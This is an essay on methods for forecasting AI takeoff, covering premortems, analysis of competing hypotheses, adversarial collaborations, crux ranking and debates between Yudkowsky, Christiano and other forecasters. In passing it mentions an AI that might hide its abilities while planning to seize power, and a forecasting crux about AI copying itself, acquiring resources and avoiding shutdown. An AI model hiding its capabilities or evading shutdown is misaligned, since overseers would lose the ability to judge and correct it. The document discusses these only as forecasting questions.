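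Takeoff forecasters can ask this question about every piece of evidence. Someone impressed by METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled should ask whether they would have trusted the same index if it had shown no change. Someone who dismisses Google DeepMind's report of no significant acceleration because the company was assessing itself should ask whether they would have dismissed a reported doubling for the same reason.

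The exercise can backfire if people have to list too many reasons. Psychologists found that people who had to list ten ways a past event could have turned out differently saw the actual outcome as more inevitable than people who had to list two. They seem to have taken the difficulty of thinking of ten as a sign that the alternatives were implausible. Two or three good reasons are probably enough.

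### Premortems

In a premortem, a group assumes that its plan has already failed and explains why. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, gives these steps:

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the plan has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone writes down every reason for the failure they can think of, including those they would normally be too tactful to mention.
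4. Each person in turn reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, until the group has recorded them all.
5. The manager looks through the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

In one of Klein's examples, a team was making software for military planners. A member who had been silent during a long kickoff meeting said in the premortem that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The algorithm's developers turned out to have a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it.

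Klein writes that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". This often-quoted figure comes from a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. But Collins points out in *The premortem* that they counted reasons without judging their quality. People gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might, and the extra reasons may all be wrong.

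Collins also describes a 2016 experiment that did assess quality. Researchers randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six that used either a premortem or brainstorming. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a new kind of fuse to a torpedo, and a panel of senior academics rated the results. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and they were better at finding serious risks that people had missed in the real project behind the scenario. This is the most encouraging result for forecasters because it compares the teams' lists with what happened in a real project, but the experiment included only about twenty teams and one scenario.

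Other experiments measured confidence. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, asked 53 students to evaluate a university's plan for handling a possible security breach. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than imagining success or doing an unrelated task did, with an effect of 0.81 standard deviations. In a second experiment with 43 students, groups did no better or worse than individuals. Collins summarises an earlier study of 178 students, in which a premortem reduced confidence in a plan for a flu lockdown about twice as much as listing its pros and cons did. Confidence rose again after the students proposed solutions, most of all in the premortem group.

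Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. If a premortem makes a forecaster say 60% instead of 80% for an event that really has an 80% chance, the expected Brier score worsens from 0.16 to 0.20.

A premortem may also direct attention to the wrong causes. Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, ran three studies and a pilot with 2,345 people, who predicted basketball and fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems lowered their confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people tended to blame the imagined failure on luck, the weather and other things outside their control, and they were no more likely to act to improve their results. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, found a similar pattern among ten teams during a year-long project. The teams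 listed 17.8 reasons for failure on average. Many of the reasons were that the game was too complex, yet few teams simplified their designs.

A forecaster who imagines that no takeoff has happened may write "governments stopped it" and leave out "I guessed the starting pace". It would help to require that at least half the reasons for the failed forecast be mistakes in the team's own model. The team should also have to write down a new forecast at the end, even if the number is the same.

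The written forecast also guards against hindsight bias, which *Hindsight bias* (2012) describes as an inability to recapture the uncertainty people felt before an event. A premortem works partly by creating a little of this bias on purpose, since a failure is easier to explain once it seems certain. Afterwards, the group has to remember that the failure is not certain.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

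Intelligence agencies in the United States and Britain recommend a more elaborate exercise, analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst draws a table with the rival hypotheses as columns and the evidence as rows, and scores each item against each hypothesis from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). The analyst then removes evidence that doesn't help distinguish the hypotheses, adds up only the negative scores for each one, and ranks them from least to most inconsistent.

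Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, show that this rule can give odd results. If hypothesis A scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and B scores 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1, then B wins by −1 to −2 because only negative scores count, although most of the evidence supports A. Suppose each of the first four items is twice as probable under A as under B, the last is half as probable, and the items are independent. The evidence then favours A by eight to one. Applied to takeoff, the rule favours vague forecasts. "AI will change the world gradually" is inconsistent with almost nothing, so it would tend to beat any forecast that gives dates.

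Mandel and colleagues tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts, who had 14 months' experience on average. Half of them, chosen at random, had half a day's training in the method and then used it. The others worked however they liked. The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, given each tribe's share of the population and 12 facts about him. The trained analysts were better at judging which facts were useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate and less coherent than the control group's.

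Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, looked at how the same analysts had reasoned:

| | Used the method | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Took the tribes' population shares into account | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered how well each fact distinguished the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Tested how sensitive the conclusion was | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
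| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The method made people more careful with the evidence but much less careful with base rates, which in this task are the tribes' shares of the population. With the base rates included, Conda is the most probable tribe at 46%, while Acanda, with 5% of the population, has an 8% chance. If the tribes are treated as equally large, Acanda comes first at 36%. An analyst who weighed all 12 facts perfectly but ignored the base rates would therefore have picked the least likely tribe. Many of those using the method also failed to follow it. Only five counted inconsistent evidence alone, as the method requires, and nine reached a conclusion that didn't match their own analysis.

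A test outside intelligence work was no more favourable. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues taught 191 law students either the method or general facts about bias, then gave them a criminal case with a main suspect. The researchers found that neither group was biased against the suspect, so the method had no bias to remove, and that the students didn't apply it properly.

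Simple arithmetic did help the intelligence analysts. Their probabilities for the four tribes often did not add up to 100%. Mandel and colleagues adjusted the numbers so that they did, then averaged them across analysts, and the average error fell by 61%. A takeoff team could do the same. If someone gives rapid takeoff 40%, slow takeoff 50% and no takeoff 30%, the total is 120%, and dividing each figure by 1.2 gives 33%, 42% and 25%. The team should collect these figures before any discussion, since averaging helps much less when members have copied each other.

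The table of hypotheses and evidence is still worth drawing. A team can fill the cells with likelihoods instead of consistency scores and write the base rates in the first row so that nobody forgets them.

### From torpedoes to takeoff

These experiments concern business plans, court cases, sports results, a torpedo project and fictional tribes. A takeoff forecast differs from all of them because nobody can check it for years. Researchers could compare the torpedo teams' lists with the risks that mattered because the project had already happened, but they can't yet do the same for a list of reasons why takeoff failed to arrive.

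The findings about missing considerations are probably the most applicable to takeoff forecasts. People stay silent out of politeness, and unanimous groups look for evidence that supports their view, whether the subject is a compensation claim or the returns to software research. Claims about accuracy are the least applicable, because the experiments that measured it found little or no benefit from a structured method. Most participants were students or fairly new to their jobs. Experienced forecasters have heard the obvious objections many times, so they may gain less. In one small study cited by Mandel and colleagues, analysis of competing hypotheses reduced bias in people without analyst experience but not in analysts.

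A team should therefore treat the output of these exercises as a list of things to check. The list is worth an afternoon's work, but doing the exercises is little reason in itself to change a probability.

### Two premortems on one forecast

Kokotajlo gives a probability of more than 50% to an intelligence explosion carrying AI past every human expert before 2029, while Erdil gives it about 20%. A team examining Kokotajlo's forecast should run two premortems, one assuming that it overestimated progress and one assuming that it underestimated progress, because a team that assumes only one kind of failure will mostly find reasons for that kind. Forecasters make both errors. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament underestimated AI at the Mathematical Olympiad but overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024. The median superforecaster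 predicted 0.32 million tonnes and the median expert 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

For the first premortem, the leader announces that it is January 2030 and no takeoff has happened. The team might write down causes like these:

| Imagined cause | Part of the forecast that failed | What to look for in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| The doubling of Anthropic's pace came from hiring and a slow earlier period | The starting pace | A second estimate at or below 2x |
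| AI did the coding, but people still had to choose the experiments | Full automation of research | Most code changes still need human guidance |
| Small experiments stopped predicting what would work in large systems | The supply of experiments | More AI labour, but no faster algorithmic progress |
| Each improvement made the next one much harder to find | The value of r | Doubling times that lengthen as AI does more of the work |
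| Governments delayed large training runs | A condition of the forecast | New laws or agreements with dates |

The last cause would not test a forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown. The other four are mistakes the team could have made, and three of them depend on quantities that companies could measure within a year.

For the second premortem, the leader announces that AI surpassed human experts in every field in spring 2028, sooner than the sceptics had predicted. One person might write that the sceptics had judged progress by released models, while companies were using much better ones internally. Another might write that the sceptics had treated computing power as a fixed limit, but better software reduced how much each experiment needed. A third might write that AI learned to choose good experiments through more practice on research problems, without needing a new kind of ability.

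Someone would probably also write that sceptics had waited for effects on employment and economic growth, which came only after the takeoff. If a takeoff inside data centres would leave the economy looking normal until it was nearly over, a normal economy in 2027 would be little evidence against an imminent takeoff, because it would be almost as likely whether or not a takeoff was a year away. Sceptics who rely on it would need other evidence, such as how often a company's researchers overrule an AI's choice of the next experiment.

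The team shouldn't turn either list into a forecast by adding up the causes. Suppose it gives takeoff before 2029 a 50% chance, then estimates the five causes of failure separately at 20%, 15%, 15%, 10% and 10%. These add up to 70%, but the team's forecast implies a 50% chance of failure. Some causes can occur together, which accounts for part of the excess. People also tend to give the parts of an event a higher total probability than the whole. Mandel and colleagues cite experiments in which students' probabilities for terrorism by Al Qaeda and by everyone else added up to 2.4 times their probability for terrorism overall.

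It is better to take one sign from the lists and ask how probable it would be in each imagined future. Suppose the team thinks a second estimate of Anthropic's pace would come out well above 2x with 80% probability if takeoff is coming before 2029, and with 25% probability if it isn't. The figures are invented, but the calculation would look like this:

| Probability of takeoff before 2029 today | If the second estimate is well above 2x | If it isn't |
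|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 21% |
| 20% | 44% | 6% |

After the exercise, both people keep their starting figures but know in advance how far they should revise them once the result is in. If the sceptic objects that a pace well above 2x would be just as likely without a takeoff, the two can argue about that claim, which is more specific than their disagreement about the date.

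## Getting opponents to find what they disagree about

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree study a question together and agree beforehand on what evidence would change their minds. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues) describes it as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests. Some fields can already run such tests. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025) reports two studies, with 6,181 participants in total, that tested rival hypotheses about political ideology and resistance to evidence. Forecasters can't run a takeoff as an experiment, so they have to look for cruxes, such as earlier events whose outcome would change someone's view of takeoff.

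A project of this kind has five steps:

1. Choose people who give very different probabilities for the same event and are willing to cooperate.
2. Have each person state the other's case, and let the other correct it.
3. List candidate cruxes, each with a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer.
4. Ask everyone how likely each crux is, and what they would think of the main event after a yes and after a no.
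5. Calculate how far each answer would move each person, and keep the questions with the largest expected effect.

### Ranking the cruxes

The fifth step comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's study of disagreement about AI risk, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published in 2024. A good crux needs an answer that would change someone's forecast, and a reasonable chance of getting that answer. In this invented example, a forecaster gives rapid takeoff a 20% chance:

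| Question | Chance of yes | Forecast after yes | Forecast after no | Expected change | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a second assessment find that a company's pace has risen again? | 40% | 32% | 12% | 9.6 points | 5.9% |
| Will AI software become 100 times more efficient within one month? | 1% | 60% | 19.6% | 0.8 points | 0.8% |
| Will a new model top a public benchmark? | 90% | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0% |

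The expected change in the first row is 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 8. A yes to the second question would change the forecast much more, but the question ranks lower because a yes is so unlikely.

Rosenberg and colleagues measure the change on a logarithmic scale, because they think going from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than going from 15% to 18%. If p is the current forecast and q the new one, the size of a change is

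D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The question's value of information is the average of D over its two answers, weighted by how likely each is. The last column shows this value divided by the value of being told whether the event will happen.

A separate measure, the value of discrimination, is how much closer together or further apart two people's views would be, on average, once they knew the answer to a question. Both people can learn a lot from the answer and still disagree as much as before.

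### The 2024 study

Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 22 people in April and May 2023 as a follow-up to the institute's 2022 tournament. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists who were worried about AI. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31. They argued on a forum and had a video call with an opponent every two weeks. They and the organisers produced about 250 ideas for cruxes, and the participants then forecast 33 quickly and four in more depth.

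The two groups hardly converged. The sceptics' median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little to do with that fall. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

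Rosenberg and colleagues found that each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so they doubt that misunderstanding explains their disagreement. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's first argument, that human survival would require many things to go right. The sceptics' own first argument was that extinction would require many things to go wrong. Each side therefore treated its own expected outcome as the default and the other's as requiring a long chain of unlikely steps, which seems too important a difference to leave out.

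Another commenter thought that an argument is probably weak if it fails to persuade people chosen for their forecasting record. This is less convincing because superforecasters underestimated AI on all four tests in the 2022 tournament, although none of those tests concerned catastrophe.

The crux that did most to bring opponents together was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off without human help. For the median pair, a sceptic called Blake and a concerned participant called Yael, the forecasts were:

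| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Averaging their odds gives a 22% chance of a yes, so the expected gap between them after the answer is known is about 21.7 points. On the study's logarithmic measure, the question reduces their disagreement by 5.35%. Nearly all of this reduction comes from Yael becoming less worried after a no, which can't be confirmed before the deadline.

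Some of this was unavoidable. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently think they are more than 10% likely to raise that to 1% later, because that would by itself put their current forecast above 0.1%. So no question could have had a large expected effect on the typical sceptic's forecast.

The groups also trusted different people's judgment. For each group, the most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group would have been much less worried if three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, but the median sceptic's view wouldn't have changed. For the typical pair of opponents, that question would increase disagreement by about 10%.

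Although the study was about catastrophe, much of the disagreement concerned takeoff. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics expected a long tail of important tasks to keep needing people, and AI's physical abilities to lag behind its intellectual ones. Concerned participants gave between a 15% and 75% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2070, while no sceptic gave more than 11.2%.

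### Which cruxes have resolved

Most of the questions stay open until 2030. The one closest to an answer is whether AI will solve new mathematical problems. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Unless the question's exact conditions exclude work with a human partner, the answer is now almost certainly yes.

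This was a big surprise about AI's abilities, but it does little to settle the argument about risk. The median concerned participant had expected to put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if the answer was yes and 23.75% if it was no. The median sceptic had expected to put it at 0.12% and 0.10%. Most of these participants had said in advance that progress on hard problems would barely change their estimates, although many people treat it as the main evidence in this debate.

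The question about the five alignment researchers is also still open. One of them, Paul Christiano, has recently become more worried about the near future.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano look for a bet

Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to find their cruxes in late 2021, mostly through blog posts and online chat. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises the exchange. Christiano expected a gradual takeoff by his test of world output, but gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance. Yudkowsky expected a sudden change once someone discovered how to make machines truly intelligent. They wanted to bet on something that would happen before takeoff, but had trouble finding it.

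The disagreement was hard to find partly because the same events could fit both views. Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper, and when it goes from 66 to 200, society is transformed. Christiano could cite the steady tripling as evidence for his view, and Yudkowsky could cite the sudden transformation for his.

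World output was no better as a test, because Yudkowsky thought it might stay normal even if Christiano were right about the technology. Regulators could keep useful AI off the market for years, and an AI planning to seize power might hide its abilities. Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could predict the years before human-level AI with much confidence, so he had few near-term predictions to bet on.

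Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one question on which their forecasts differed. In November 2021, Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky by at least two to one, so a reader who had thought the two equally likely to have the better picture of AI should now think there is about a 67% chance that Yudkowsky does. If AI had failed, the result would have favoured Christiano by only about 1.1 to one. Neither outcome would have been strong evidence, and the bet was about how fast AI would improve at mathematics, not whether takeoff would be abrupt.

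Christiano also made a more relevant prediction, that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, which looks like the mediocre stage. The evidence so far supports this prediction, though nobody knows how long the stage will last.

It may be short, on Christiano's own current view. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and said the risk of an AI takeover in the next year was more like 10% than 1%. Constantin's (2026) headline, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, makes the takeover estimate sound a little more exact than it was. If superintelligence arrived by late 2027 and soon doubled world output within a year, no four-year doubling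 would have come first, so the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's test.

Mowshowitz presents these forecasts as a response to METR's report. Christiano has therefore moved towards the faster timescale Yudkowsky had in mind, but apparently because of a new measurement, not because Yudkowsky persuaded him.

### A joint statement by two opposing teams

In July 2025, members of two teams with very different expectations about AI met at a two-day workshop to look for strong disagreements about the near future. One team had written *AI 2027*. The other, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, had written *AI as Normal Technology*, in which they predict that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. To their surprise, the participants found none.

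They turned this into a statement that Asterisk published in November. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) lists eleven points of agreement. The most useful one concerns "strong AGI", defined as AI that learns, adapts and works independently at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything they can. Both teams agree that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, because whenever AI automates one part of research, something else holds back the rest. They also agree that if strong AGI arrived within ten years, the result would not be normal at all.

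The dispute is mainly about whether strong AGI can arrive soon. Kapoor and Narayanan think nobody can build it in a laboratory alone, because it needs feedback from the real world, which limits the pace. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI automates AI research. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls this self-improvement loop the biggest disagreement between the two sides, and expects the loop within two to ten years.

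Kapoor and Narayanan have also written that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved. This could serve as a crux, but the teams would first have to agree on what "recursive self-improvement" means, because in the broad sense it is already under way.

The agreement about dates hasn't lasted. Both teams thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. A year later, Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the AI Futures Project's forecasters all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Claude had a human partner, so the prediction about science hasn't strictly failed, but it now looks much less likely to hold. The teams also said they were working on measures that would show early which of their two futures was happening, and these would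 now be more valuable than the list of agreements.

### Mapping disagreements without the opponents

An adversarial collaboration takes a lot of busy people's time. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to make a similar map of the debate from what people had already said in public. They used several language models to break arguments from Lex Fridman's podcast into chains of premises. Each premise was a claim about present facts, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition, or a value judgement.

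The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments to find premises that could not both be true. They also separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if a root disagreement were settled. For example, Yann LeCun thinks people can manage the risks of AI step by step, and Roman Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today. They differ on how quickly its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure.

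This was typical of the speakers, who differed on existential risk mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes. That is encouraging for anyone looking for cruxes, because evidence can bear on both but would do little to settle a clash of values.

The models also had to supply many premises that speakers left unstated. About three quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one such premise, and speakers left out about a third of their causal premises. In an argument for rapid takeoff, the claim that each improvement makes the next one easier is this kind of premise. Two human coders checked the chains for a sample of thirty speakers, but a model can still supply a premise that the speaker would reject. In a real collaboration, the speaker could object. Koçak and colleagues present their method as a guide for observers, not a way to reconcile opponents, which seems the right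 use for it.

### When opponents can make progress

Opponents need to imagine the same event when they read a question. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect their participants often didn't. When asked to suppose that an AI had resisted being shut down, a worried person might picture it fighting off a government, while a sceptic might picture something trivial that technically met the question's criteria. One participant called a forecast about AI seeking resources and self-preservation essentially meaningless, because so much depended on who was judging. A takeoff question about whether AI research is "twice as fast" should therefore name the index, the baseline and the organisation that will measure it.

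The two sides also need forecasts that differ about the near future. The search in July 2025 failed because their forecasts diverged only after AI had automated AI research, which both placed years away. That is changing as the predicted date gets closer. In November 2026, Patel asked Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil what they expected from 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Within about a year, the results will count against at least one of their forecasts.

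Finally, they have to agree on what a result would mean before they see it. Suppose Kokotajlo, at 50%, and Erdil, at 20%, both accept the invented likelihoods from the premortem example for a second estimate of Anthropic's pace. The gap between them would then change like this:

| | Kokotajlo | Erdil | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| Estimate well above 2x | 76% | 44% | 32 points |
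| Any lower estimate | 21% | 6% | 15 points |

Averaging the probabilities they give to a high estimate, as Rosenberg and colleagues do, gives an expected gap of about 22 points. One measurement would then close roughly a quarter of the gap in percentage points, far more than the best crux did for Blake and Yael. The two men would still disagree, because Kokotajlo's odds would be four times Erdil's whatever the result. Evidence that both interpret the same way moves their forecasts in the same direction, and the forecasts end up close together only if the evidence is strong enough to push both towards 0% or 100%.

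If Erdil instead thought a high estimate equally likely either way, he would stay at 20%. A high estimate would then widen the gap to 56 percentage points, and each would probably accuse the other of ignoring the evidence. It is much easier to find out before the estimate arrives that they would interpret it differently.
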